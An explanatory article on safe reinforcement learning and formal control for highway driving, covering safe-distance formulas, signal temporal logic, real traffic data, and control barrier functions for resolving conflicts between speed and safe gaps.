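# Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway Driving: When Performance and Safety Requirements Conflict

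## What does it mean to build a safe controller for highway driving?

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn a task by trial and error without causing harm, either during training or in use. Highway driving is a common test case. An automated car has to make progress and get into the correct lane for its exit without hitting anyone.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) proposed a three-step method that takes a safe controller, improves it by learning, and bounds the probability that the result behaves unsafely. They tried it on a small mobile robot that had to reach a goal and evade a single moving obstacle in a prescribed manner. In their discussion, they name highway driving as a more complex problem. They write that it is very hard there to meet the performance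 and safety requirements simultaneously while computing the controller, but that "often a safe controller exists".

That remark makes two claims, both weaker than they may sound. The first is that it is difficult to compute one rule that provably meets both requirements. This does not mean that no car can be both quick and safe on a highway. The second is that a safe controller exists, which is a low bar, since a car that sits behind a lorry and misses its exit may be perfectly safe. Krasowski and colleagues offered no proof of either claim and ran no highway experiment, leaving the case to future work. They presented the paper at a control conference in Singapore in December 2023.

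The remark is still worth taking seriously because two of its four authors, Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff, had built a highway planner before, but it is an informed judgement and should not be cited as a research finding. Krasowski's 2024 dissertation, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, again gives efficiency and safety on highways as an example of conflicting aims, but only in half a sentence. Researchers have continued to address the two aims together, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), subtitled "A Unified Framework for Safety and Efficiency".

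### Controllers, synthesis and learning

A controller is a rule that turns a state into a command. On a highway the state contains the car's own speed and position and those of the vehicles around it, and the command is an acceleration and a steering angle. Time runs in small steps. If $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $u_k$ the command, then

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \qquad u_k = \mathbf{u}(x_k),$$

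where $f$ describes how the world responds and $\mathbf{u}$ is the controller. Nothing here requires the rule to be clever. "Brake if the gap ahead is under 30 m, otherwise hold the speed" is a controller.

Controller synthesis takes a model of the system and a formal requirement, and computes a controller that satisfies the requirement. In verification, by contrast, engineers write a control rule first and check it afterwards. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) surveys synthesis methods, which are called "correct-by-construction". The guarantee is only as reliable as the model, and a model of traffic has to include other drivers. Because their next actions are unknown, a cautious model assigns a set of possible next states to each state and command. The controller then has to satisfy the requirement whichever of those next states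 occurs.

A safe controller has to meet a safety specification and pursue a performance objective. The safety specification defines what must never happen, and each run of the car either meets it or doesn't. The standard example is keeping a safe distance, which means leaving a gap large enough for the car to stop without a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes fully. The performance objective defines what the car should do as well as possible within those limits, such as making progress or reaching an exit, and it can be met to varying degrees.

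Reinforcement learning gets to a controller without solving for it. A learning program, the agent, observes the situation and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, together with the next observation, and the cycle repeats. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, so a trained policy is a controller too. The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, which has five ingredients: the possible observations, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one observation to the next under each action, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that sets the weight of later rewards. The agent searches for the policy with the largest expected value of

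$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In traffic, the transition probabilities would have to account for the habits of every other driver. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns from experience instead. This makes the method attractive, but the policy starts out more or less random, and the agent finds out which actions are bad by taking some of them. Krasowski points out that random exploration inherently contradicts a safety guarantee, which is why most training of this sort happens in simulation.

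### Writing a requirement down

A program needs a more precise requirement than "keep a safe distance". Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on measured quantities over time. Its building blocks are predicates, which are statements about a single instant that are either true or false. Each predicate has a function $h$ of the state $x$ and is true exactly when $h(x) \geq 0$. For "the gap is at least 20 m", $h(x)$ is the gap in meters minus 20.

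Temporal operators then stretch predicates over a window of time:

- $G_{[0,2]}\,\varphi$, "always": $\varphi$ holds at every moment of the next two seconds.
- $F_{[0,10]}\,\varphi$, "eventually": $\varphi$ holds at some moment in the next ten seconds. "The car reaches the exit lane within ten seconds" has this form.
- $\varphi_1\,U_{[0,10]}\,\varphi_2$, "until": $\varphi_2$ becomes true within ten seconds, and $\varphi_1$ holds up to that point. "Stay in this lane until there is a 40 m gap in the next one" has this form.

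Strictly, only "until" is needed. "Eventually $\varphi$" means "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" means that "not $\varphi$" never eventually happens.

Every STL specification has a robustness value, written $\rho$: a number for one run that is zero or more exactly when the run satisfies the specification. Take "for the next two seconds the gap stays above 20 m", with a gap of exactly 20 m counted as acceptable. "Always" has to hold at the worst moment, so a natural robustness value is the smallest margin in the window:

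$$\rho = \min_{t \in [0,2]} \big(\text{gap}(t) - 20\big).$$

Suppose a sensor reads the gap every half second in two different runs.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, gap (m) | 31 | 27 | 24 | 22 | 23 | |
| Run A, gap − 20 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Run B, gap (m) | 31 | 26 | 21 | 18 | 22 | |
| Run B, gap − 20 | 11 | 6 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

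Run A satisfies the specification by a margin of 2 m. Run B violates it by 2 m, and its recovery at the end does not change this result. If the requirement were "eventually the gap reaches 30 m", the calculation would take the largest margin instead of the smallest, and both runs would pass with a value of 1 because of their first reading.

Because this number comes from only five readings, it can miss a real gap that dips below 20 m and recovers within half a second, between one reading and the next. Also, the definition fixes only the sign of $\rho$. In their robot experiment, Krasowski and colleagues gave every violating run a value of −1 and every satisfying run a score that rose with progress towards the goal and with speed in getting there. A high value in that experiment therefore indicates a quick robot, not a wide safety margin.

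STL formulas for highways can be very simple. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses a small driving simulator in which the agent sees the four closest vehicles ahead of it. One formula is true when a given car is in front and too close, and another is true when the agent has not driven fast for ten steps. The formulas feed into the agent's reward, so they influence what it learns but don't prohibit any action.

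### The highway task

Most of the evidence discussed here uses the driving task from *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020), in which Krasowski, Wang and Althoff built and tested the earlier planner. The road has two or three lanes in the direction of travel. The ego vehicle, which is the automated car being controlled, drives among up to six relevant neighbours: a leader and a follower in its own lane and in the lane on each side. A goal area in a particular lane ahead represents an exit.

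The agent receives 16 numbers. Twelve are the distances and relative speeds of the six neighbouring vehicles, within a sensing range of 150 m. The other four are the ego vehicle's speed, its acceleration, and its distances to the goal area along and across the road. The agent chooses among three high-level actions: change left, change right, or continue in the lane. A separate trajectory planner turns the choice into motion, and a lane change takes about two seconds. A fourth action keeps the car in its lane under a cruise control that the authors had verified as safe. The planner uses it only when it can verify no other action as safe.

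The tests use real traffic from *The highD Dataset* (2018). Krajewski, Bock and colleagues flew a camera drone beside German highways near Cologne in 2017 and 2018 and extracted every vehicle's path from the video. The data cover 16.5 hours at six sites, with about 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes. Mean speeds cluster around 80 km/h for trucks and 120 km/h for cars. Drivers could hardly see the drone, so their behaviour should be natural.

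Krasowski, Wang and Althoff turn a recording into a test scenario by replacing one vehicle with the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle starts from the replaced vehicle's first state, and the goal area is centred on that vehicle's last position. A human driver reached every goal, so each scenario is solvable in at least that sense, but the driver may not have kept a safe distance all the way. Krajewski and colleagues report that the critical manoeuvres in their data come mainly from tailgating and risky lane changes, so some goals may have been reachable only by following too closely.

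The recordings have limits that affect any claim about safety. Each one covers roughly 420 m of road, which a car at 120 km/h crosses in under 13 seconds, and the scenarios last about that long. That is enough time for a lane change or two, but not for a long wait behind a truck. The team flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so the data contain no night driving or heavy rain. Replayed cars also follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, so if the ego vehicle cuts in, the car behind will not brake in response.

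A traffic simulator removes that last limit but is less realistic. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is an open-source program that simulates each vehicle individually as it moves through a road network, including multi-lane roads and lane changes. Employees of the German Aerospace Center began developing it in the early 2000s, and the project is now called Eclipse SUMO. Other programs can control a running simulation through its interfaces, so a learning agent can drive one car while the others respond to it. Those responses follow a driver model, which may not match how people drive. SUMO is also deterministic by default, so an experimenter who wants to estimate a probability has to turn on randomness and choose its form.

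### Three kinds of assurance

Papers on this subject use "safe" for claims of very different strength. The strongest is a worst-case proof that every run the model allows satisfies the specification. In the model used by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff's planner, surrounding vehicles can do anything within their physical limits and certain traffic rules, such as the ban on driving backward on a highway. The proof therefore doesn't cover a driver who reverses to catch a missed exit.

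Worst-case safety proofs also differ in how much time they cover. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff tabulate learning methods for automated driving by the guarantee each one gives. Among the highway methods, some guarantee safety for unlimited time, some only for the planning horizon, and some for a single time step. A one-step guarantee is weak because a car can avoid a collision for one more step and already be too late to prevent one by braking. Other methods in the table have no guarantee because they rely on predictions of what other drivers will do, which may be wrong.

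A weaker claim bounds the probability of a violation. Yin and colleagues write the typical form as $\mathbb{P}(\text{specification holds}) \geq 1 - \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, up to one run in twenty may be unsafe. A bound estimated from test runs also needs a stated confidence level, because a bad controller can pass a small number of tests by chance. This approach doesn't require an explicit model of traffic, only a simulator or a set of trials. However, the bound applies only to the distribution of situations that the test runs came from, and that distribution must not change over time. For example, test runs in sunny weekday traffic near Cologne would support a bound only for traffic of that kind.

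The third option is to add a penalty to the reward. In the highway task, the reward gives 100 points for reaching the goal area and subtracts 100 for a collision, with smaller terms for progress, being in the goal lane and driving too close. The penalty only makes a policy that crashes score worse on average, so the agent will tend to move away from it. Wang and Althoff state that shaping the reward can improve safety but cannot guarantee it, and Krasowski observes that the vast majority of research called safe reinforcement learning takes this approach.

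A system can use both a penalty and a proof. The planner of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff kept the collision penalty, while a safety layer between the agent and the car blocked every action it could not verify. The proof holds without the penalty, but an agent that has learned some caution from the penalty may have fewer actions blocked.

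## Why do progress and safety compete for the same space on a highway?

A car makes progress on a busy highway by moving into gaps, either closing up behind the car ahead or merging between two cars in the next lane. It stays safe by leaving gaps empty, both in front of itself and in front of the car behind. Light traffic has room for both, but dense traffic often doesn't. With a simple braking calculation, we can estimate when there is too little room for both.

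### The safe distance

In *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, Althoff and Lösch (2016) start from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most countries have ratified and which requires drivers to keep a safe distance.

To turn this into metres, let the leader drive at speed $v_l$ and the follower at $v_f$, and let both brake at the same maximum rate $a$. A car that brakes from speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2a)$ before it stands still. The leader brakes at time zero, so it stops after $v_l^2/(2a)$. The follower carries on at constant speed for its reaction time $\delta$, which uses up $v_f\,\delta$, and then needs another $v_f^2/(2a)$ to stop. It ends up behind the leader if the initial gap is at least

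$$d = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2a} + v_f\,\delta .$$

This compares only the two stopping points. Althoff and Lösch proved that this is enough to rule out a collision when both cars brake equally hard. With unequal braking, the check can miss a collision. In their counterexample, the follower drives at 30 m/s, 20 m behind a leader at 20 m/s. The leader brakes at 3 m/s², and the follower reacts after one second and brakes at 10 m/s². Measured from the follower's starting point, the follower should stop at 75 m and the leader at 87 m, so the check passes. But after three seconds, the follower would be at 70 m and the leader at 66.5 m, so they would already have collided.

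At equal speeds the first term vanishes and only the reaction time matters. Althoff and Lösch assume 0.3 s for an automated car, based on their own experience with such vehicles. In the studies they cite, people take around 1 s to react and 2.2 to 2.3 s to reach full braking, because drivers tend to brake too carefully at first. Althoff and Lösch use 2 s for human drivers as a compromise.

Equal braking is a generous assumption. If the leader can brake harder than the follower, with maximum rates $a_l$ and $a_f$, the distance becomes

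$$d = \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f} - \frac{v_l^2}{2a_l} + v_f\,\delta .$$

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) uses this version, with maximum braking of 10.5 m/s² for the leader and 10 m/s² for the follower. The difference adds less than 3 m to the required gap at 120 km/h. If the leader could brake at 11.5 m/s² and the follower at only 8 m/s², the difference would add 21 m, twice the distance the automated car needs for its reaction time.

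| Both cars at 120 km/h | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.3 s reaction, equal braking | 10 m |
| 1 s reaction, equal braking | 33 m |
| 2 s reaction, equal braking | 67 m |
| 0.3 s reaction, leader 10.5 m/s², follower 10 m/s² | 13 m |
| 0.3 s reaction, leader 11.5 m/s², follower 8 m/s² | 31 m |

Other formal rules are stricter. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that defines safety by who would be to blame for a crash. Its distance formula, which *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) reproduces, also allows for the follower accelerating while it reacts. If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s², the required distance increases by about 3 m for a reaction time of 0.3 s and about 10 m for 1 s. None of these formulas covers a leader that hits a wreck and stops faster than it could by braking.

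### Fitting into the next lane

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 120 km/h and changes lanes into a gap between two cars that are also driving at 120 km/h. It needs 10 m to the car ahead, 4.5 m for its own length, and 33 m to the car behind, assuming that car's driver takes one second to react. That adds up to about 48 m. A time gap of 1.4 s between the two cars, which is ordinary in busy traffic, is 46.7 m at this speed, about 1 m too short.

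So the gap is a metre too short for the car, though it would be long enough if the driver behind reacted slightly faster. With the 2 s reaction time that Althoff and Lösch use for people, the ego vehicle would need 81 m, or a time gap of 2.4 s. Most of that length lies behind the ego vehicle. Its fast reactions shorten the gap it needs ahead, but not the gap needed by the human driver behind it.

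A human driver would probably move over anyway, and the car behind would drop back within a few seconds, usually without incident. But if the traffic ahead makes an emergency stop before then, the car behind may not be able to stop in time. A controller with a strict safety specification therefore has to rule out the manoeuvre. The ego vehicle stays in its lane at a safe distance from the car ahead, and misses the exit if no larger gap appears in time.

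Differences in speed make this much harder. An ego vehicle may be stuck behind a truck at 80 km/h while traffic in the next lane moves at 120 km/h. If it changes lanes still at 80 km/h and then brakes fully, a driver approaching from behind, again with a one-second reaction time, needs 72 m to avoid hitting it. The ego vehicle needs no extra distance to the faster car ahead, so the required gap is about 76 m, or 2.3 s.

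The ego vehicle could speed up first, but this takes space in its own lane. At 120 km/h, its safe distance to the truck is 49 m. It gains 31 m on the truck while accelerating at 2 m/s² and another 22 m during a two-second lane change, so it would have to start accelerating about 100 m behind the truck. In dense traffic, a gap that size is unlikely to stay empty for long.

### What human drivers do instead

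UDV, the German insurers' accident research unit, filmed 20 stretches of German motorway by drone for three hours each to measure how much distance drivers leave to the vehicle ahead (*Distance-related behaviour on motorways*, 2024). Germany's recommended minimum distance in metres is half the speedometer reading in km/h, so 60 m at 120 km/h, or 1.8 s. UDV treats any gap under 2 s as critical.

On two-lane carriageways, more than 60% of the gaps in the left lane were under 2 s, compared with 23% in the right lane. The most common left-lane gaps were between 1 and 2 s, a range that includes the 1.4 s in the example. The share of short gaps rose steadily with traffic load for cars but hardly changed for trucks. Large gaps are therefore scarcest in heavy traffic, when a car may have to wait longest for one.

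In three out of ten changes from the right lane to the middle lane, drivers used a gap of 100 m or less. At least 80% of the vehicles that moved left had a faster vehicle behind them, and in about a quarter of those cases it was at least 20 km/h faster. Near junctions, where exits force drivers to change lanes, UDV counted between 16 and 65 lane changes per 100 vehicles, compared with 4 to 20 on the open road.

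German accident statistics for 2022 list insufficient distance as about 30% of the recorded driving errors on motorways. UDV's comparison of accident black spots with an equal number of control sites gives less clear evidence that short gaps cause crashes. On three-lane roads, short gaps in the left lane were more common at the control sites (52%) than at the black spots (43%).

Maierhofer and colleagues checked whether drivers obeyed traffic law. They translated German traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention and court decisions into metric temporal logic, which is related to STL but uses true-or-false statements instead of measured quantities. Their safe-distance rule applies to every vehicle ahead in the same lane, and a car that straddles a line counts as being in both lanes. If another vehicle cuts in, the ego vehicle has three seconds to restore the distance.

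The same rules also require progress. A car must not drive so slowly that it obstructs traffic, and it must not brake abruptly without a reason. Two other rules affect a car heading for an exit. It may not drive faster than the traffic to its left, except in situations such as queues, so it generally cannot pass slow cars on the right. It also may not move into the rightmost lane while a vehicle ahead is about to enter that lane from an access ramp. If an on-ramp comes shortly before the exit, this rule can keep the car out of the lane it needs.

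The team checked more than 2,500 vehicles against these rules, most of them from the highD recordings. About 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept the speed limit, and only 37% obeyed every rule tested. More than a third failed the distance test even though it was lenient for humans. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 s and so required about 13 m at 120 km/h.

In that count, a vehicle fails if it breaks the rule even once. Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, counted time steps in highD instead, and found that vehicles violated the safe distance in 11.5% of them and the speed limit in 36.7%. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other because they measure different things. The distance rule is still in use, and *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to check driving decisions proposed by a large language model.

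### Do large gaps attract other drivers?

Critics of cautious automated cars also object that if a car leaves a large gap, another driver will move into it. The automated car must then drop back to restore its distance, which opens a new gap for another driver to take. Each cut-in slows the car's progress and briefly leaves it too close to the car ahead. Some people have therefore argued that deliberately keeping an unsafe gap would be safer.

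Althoff and Lösch tested the premise that a safe automated car needs an unusually large gap. They used recordings from two mornings in June 2005, covering 6,101 vehicles on a stretch of US Highway 101 about 640 m long and 2,442 on Lankershim Boulevard, a US city street. For every vehicle, at intervals of 0.1 s, they divided the actual gap by the safe distance, so a result below 1 means the gap was unsafe. They then repeated the calculation as if each vehicle were automated, keeping its path and speed but cutting the reaction time from 2 s to 0.3 s. Both calculations assume a dry road and a maximum braking of 8 m/s².

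| Share of gaps that were unsafe | Human (2 s) | Automated (0.3 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Highway 101, following | 61.0% | 1.1% |
| Highway 101, just after a cut-in | 78.6% | 14.1% |
| Lankershim Boulevard, following | 51.6% | 3.3% |
| Lankershim Boulevard, just after a cut-in | 48.3% | 10.6% |

An automated car could thus follow about as closely as people already do and nearly always be safe, so it would not leave other drivers an unusually large gap. The result barely changed with values of 0.2 s and 0.4 s. On Highway 101, 29% of merging drivers moved into a gap that was already too short by the human standard. This counts against the advice to tailgate, because a short gap evidently doesn't keep people out.

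The study included no automated cars, so it doesn't show whether people would treat one differently, for instance by cutting in more often because they expect it to yield. It also assumes that the car's sensors track every surrounding vehicle without significant extra delay. The percentages exclude gaps longer than five times the safe distance. The data cover 75 minutes of morning traffic in California, and the assumption of equal braking matters more at German motorway speeds, because the extra distance needed when the car ahead brakes harder grows with the square of the speed. Even so, the 31 m from the unfavourable case in the first table is shorter than a 1.4 s gap at 120 km/h, so I don't expect a different braking assumption alone to make the objection hold for following in a lane.

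Cut-ins still slow an automated car, though often only slightly. Suppose a driver merges 5 m ahead of it, with both cars at 120 km/h and a safe distance of 10 m. If the automated car brakes gently, at 1 m/s², its gap becomes safe again after about one second, mainly because a slower follower needs less room. This is well within the three seconds that Maierhofer and colleagues allow. A much slower merging car would require harder braking, and Althoff and Lösch consider it unreasonable to brake fully just to restore the distance at once.

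The car is vulnerable to a collision during that second, regardless of who is legally at fault. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) states that the automated vehicle is not responsible for a collision caused by another vehicle's reckless cut-in. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't protect the passengers from the crash.

### What safe distances do to traffic as a whole

The gap each car keeps also limits how many cars a road can carry. In a column of identical cars of length $L$, all at speed $v$ in metres per second and with gap $d$, one lane carries

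$$q = \frac{3600\,v}{d + L}$$

vehicles per hour. At 120 km/h, with cars 4.5 m long, a gap of 60 m gives about 1,900 vehicles per hour. A gap of 31 m gives about 3,400, and a gap of 10 m about 8,300. The last figure is a ceiling that no real road would reach, since it leaves no room for anyone to change lanes. *Communication and Computing Resource Optimization for Connected Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports the same relationship from its model: throughput falls as the safety distance grows. *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proposes building the safety requirement into the definition of capacity, so that traffic which flows well by tailgating would not count.

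A full lane causes trouble when cars merge into it. *Ramp Metering to Maximize Freeway Throughput under Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2022) compares two policies for releasing cars from an on-ramp when vehicles must keep a minimum gap, 26.5 m at free-flow speed. The main road starts at the density that gives the highest flow, with every car exactly at its safe distance, so any car that enters forces others to slow down. Flow dropped downstream of the ramp under both policies, and the drop was on average 15% worse under the policy with less accurate traffic measurements. Both policies followed the same distance rule, so better measurements can recover some of the flow lost to keeping safe gaps.

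### Predicting what the neighbours will do

A planner can't assume, as we have so far, that the cars in the next lane will hold their speed until someone brakes. It has to decide which future movements of other vehicles to guard against, and this choice determines how much free road it has left.

The most cautious approach guards against everything a vehicle could physically do. In a lane of cars 1.4 s apart at 120 km/h, each front bumper is about 51 m behind the next. If each car can brake at 10.5 m/s² and accelerate at 5 m/s², then after one second it could be anywhere in a 12 m stretch of road, counting its own length. The stretch grows to 36 m after two seconds. After about two and a half seconds, the stretches of neighbouring cars meet, and no point in the lane is certain to be free. A lane change takes about two seconds, so the ego vehicle would arrive at about the time the last free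 space disappears. If the neighbours might also change lanes, their stretches spread into the ego vehicle's own lane.

Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, describes this conflict on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. If the prediction includes everything an oncoming car could physically do, it includes swerving across at any time, so the ego vehicle could never safely pass one. Total safety is impossible in any case, because another driver can always run into the ego vehicle from behind.

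Most cars keep their lane and roughly their speed over the next few seconds, and a planner that predicts only these most likely movements will find far more usable gaps. But when another driver departs from the prediction, Koschi points out, the ego vehicle may no longer be able to avoid a collision. On the open stretches that UDV filmed, drivers made 4 to 20 lane changes per 100 vehicles, so a planner that expects everyone to stay in lane will be wrong fairly often.

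Koschi's compromise is to guard against every maneuver by other road users that is both physically possible and legal. This includes emergency braking, full acceleration and rapid lane changes, but excludes swerving into oncoming traffic and driving at 120 km/h through a town. This is the idea behind legal safety, which means never causing a collision as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. It leaves the planner enough space to drive and is the most defensible of the options.

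However, the guarantee now depends on other drivers obeying the rules. In the highD data above, a prediction that capped every car at the speed limit would have been wrong in more than a third of all time steps. Koschi accepts that slight speeding is common, and wants the prediction to adapt automatically when someone breaks a rule. Gressenbuch and Althoff reply that this may come too late in critical situations, since the planner reacts only after detecting the violation. They trained neural networks to forecast violations up to four seconds ahead from the previous 1.6 seconds of driving. The networks predicted speeding well, but their forecasts of safe-distance violations got worse over longer horizons. They failed to predict unnecessary hard braking more than about two seconds ahead, so such forecasts could not justify following more closely.

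## Why not put both requirements into one specification or one reward?

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 120 km/h, 100 m behind a car that holds a steady 90 km/h. For the next ten seconds it has to keep its speed and also a gap of at least 1.8 s, which is 60 m at 120 km/h. With $v$ for its speed in m/s and $D$ for the gap in metres, one STL formula covers both requirements:

$$G_{[0,10]}(v \geq 33.3)\ \wedge\ G_{[0,10]}(D \geq 1.8\,v),$$

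where $\wedge$ means "and".

The gap closes at 8.3 m/s, shrinking to 60 m after 4.8 s and 17 m after 10 s, so a car that meets the speed requirement must break the gap requirement. Driving faster makes this worse. While the car stays in that lane, no command satisfies the whole formula, though each half is easy to satisfy alone. The car can hold its speed if it ignores the gap requirement, or slow to 90 km/h, where it needs a gap of only 45 m, if it ignores the speed requirement.

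### Solving the formula by optimisation

Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, turn an STL formula into the constraints of an optimisation problem. They divide time into steps. For every predicate and every step $t$ they add a variable $z_t$ that must be 0 or 1, and tie it to the predicate function $h$ with two inequalities:

$$h(x_t) \leq M z_t - \epsilon, \qquad -h(x_t) \leq M(1 - z_t) - \epsilon.$$

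Here $M$ is a very large number and $\epsilon$ a very small one. The second inequality forces $h$ above zero when $z_t = 1$, so the predicate holds, and the first forces $h$ below zero when $z_t = 0$. "Always" means that every $z_t$ in the window equals 1, and "eventually" means that at least one does. A solver searches for the sequence of commands that minimizes the objective while satisfying these constraints and the vehicle model. The controller carries out the first command, measures the new state and solves the problem again, which is called model predictive control.

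With half-second steps, the car-following formula needs 42 of these variables. The solver would report that the problem has no solution. When a solution exists, the formula holds for the predicted run. But Raman and colleagues assume an exact forecast of the surroundings, and their case studies are a small power grid and a building's heating and cooling. On a highway, the forecast would have to include how every neighbouring vehicle will accelerate and steer over the next few seconds.

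Computing time is another obstacle. Problems of this kind are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Formulas that use only "always" and "and" with linear predicates are an exception, because they don't need the 0-or-1 variables. The car-following formula is one of these. "Reach the exit lane within ten seconds" does need them, because the solver has to choose when the car gets there. Merging needs them too, because the car must end up either ahead of or behind each neighbour. The exception therefore covers staying in lane but not most of what a driver wants to do on a highway.

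Raman and colleagues timed the solver on a trivial system over 30 steps. The simplest formula took about 7 milliseconds. A formula with nested "eventually" operators took 0.2 seconds when the solver only had to satisfy it, and 239 seconds when the problem also encoded the robustness value. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reduces the computation by splitting a long formula into shorter ones that cover separate time intervals.

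Encoding the robustness value lets Raman and colleagues accept a value slightly below zero, and so a limited violation, when the problem has no solution. In the car-following example, though, the robustness value is the smaller of two margins, one in m/s and one in metres. Maximising it makes the car drive about 3.4 m/s (12 km/h) too slowly and end up about 3.4 m too close. If the designer writes the speed in km/h instead, the car drives about 10 km/h too slowly and ends up about 10 m too close, which triples the safety violation. Both solutions break both requirements.

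### Handing the conflict back to a person

A solver can also help explain a failure. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) uses one to find a small set of constraints that contradict each other, trace them back to parts of the formula, and suggest new numbers for those parts. For the highway formula, the possible repairs include cutting the time gap from 1.8 s to 0.5 s, lowering the required speed to about 106 km/h, or shortening the window to 4.8 s. A designer would presumably choose the lower speed. The car would still be closing on the car ahead at that speed, so the repair lasts only ten seconds.

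In one of their driving examples, two cars start from rest, each 1 m from a crossing. The other car accelerates at 2 m/s². The ego vehicle must always accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², and the two cars must never both be within half a metre of the crossing at the same time. At 2.5 m/s², the ego vehicle is still in this zone when the other car enters it, and at 1.5 m/s² it enters before the other car has left. The ego vehicle could meet the safety requirement if it were allowed to wait. The lower limit on acceleration works like a performance requirement, and it makes a simple safety requirement impossible to meet.

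Ghosh and colleagues also consider specifications in which the car guarantees certain behaviour if its surroundings meet a condition. For example, a designer could require the ego vehicle to keep both its speed and its gap if the leader drives at 120 km/h or more. This formula has a solution, but an "if–then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Behind a leader at 90 km/h, any behaviour therefore satisfies the formula, including a crash. To prevent this, the designer has to make the distance requirement unconditional.

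These repairs are made before the system runs. *Event-Based Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis for Single and Multi-Robot Tasks* (Gundana and Kress-Gazit, 2020) also addresses conflicts that appear during a run. It presents a controller for robots that must meet deadlines and react to events such as alarms. Before the run, the controller warns the user about goals that may conflict. During the run, it compares the distance to each goal with the furthest the robot could travel in the time left, so it can often report a failure before it happens. If no command satisfies the active requirements, the robot stops and the user gets an explanation.

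Stopping is a reasonable response for a small robot in a laboratory, but a car travelling at 120 km/h creates a new danger if it stops in its lane, and the passenger has no time to rewrite the specification. Krasowski and colleagues likewise consider feedback to the user usually impractical for autonomous systems in the real world. Gundana and Kress-Gazit also acknowledge that their method can stop too early, when ranking the conflicting goals would have produced a workable command.

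### A hard limit on distance and a soft one on speed

Cruise control can settle the conflict without asking anyone. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2014), Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada treated the safe gap as a hard constraint and the driver's chosen speed as a soft one. They used the same 1.8 s gap rule as the example.

The hard constraint uses a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that is zero or more exactly when the state is safe. For the gap rule, $h = D - 1.8\,v$. A controller could keep $h$ from ever falling, but this would be far too strict for a car with room to spare. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, instead require

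$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The car may use up its spare distance quickly while it has plenty and more slowly as it runs out. At $h = 0$ it may not use any more. A car that starts with $h \geq 0$ and always obeys the condition therefore never breaks the gap rule.

In the example, take $\alpha(h) = k h$ with a constant $k$. The leader drives at $v_l$ and the ego vehicle accelerates at $a$, so $\dot{h} = v_l - v - 1.8\,a$. The condition becomes an upper limit on acceleration:

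$$a \leq \frac{k\,(D - 1.8\,v) - (v - v_l)}{1.8}.$$

At the start the spare distance is 40 m and the closing speed is 8.3 m/s. With $k = 0.5$ per second the limit is 6.5 m/s², so the car can hold its speed. After 2.8 s, when the gap is 77 m, the limit falls to zero and the car has to slow down. Its hardest braking is 1.6 m/s², and at ten seconds it is doing 93 km/h with a gap of 47 m. The choice of $k$ decides how late the car reacts:

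| Condition | Gap when braking starts | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ may never fall | 100 m | 4.6 m/s² |
| $k = 0.2$ | 100 m | 0.9 m/s² |
| $k = 0.5$ | 77 m | 1.6 m/s² |
| $k = 1$ | 68 m | 2.2 m/s² |
| $k$ extremely large | 60 m | 4.6 m/s² |

The soft constraint concerns the speed error $v - v_d$, where $v_d$ is the desired speed. Ames and colleagues ask for the squared error to shrink at a set rate $\varepsilon$, but allow a shortfall $\delta$, known as slack. With acceleration as the command, a simplified version of their program is

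$$\min_{a,\,\delta}\ a^2 + p\,\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2(v - v_d)\,a + \varepsilon (v - v_d)^2 \leq \delta$$

and the barrier condition. The weight $p$ makes slack expensive. This is a quadratic program, meaning that the cost contains squares and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, and a computer can solve a small one many times a second. Because $\delta$ can be as large as necessary, the speed goal can never make the program unsolvable. An earlier method that Ames and colleagues discuss yields no control law at all when safety and performance conflict. Here the car settles behind its leader at 90 km/h, and the slack stays above zero for as long as the leader is there.

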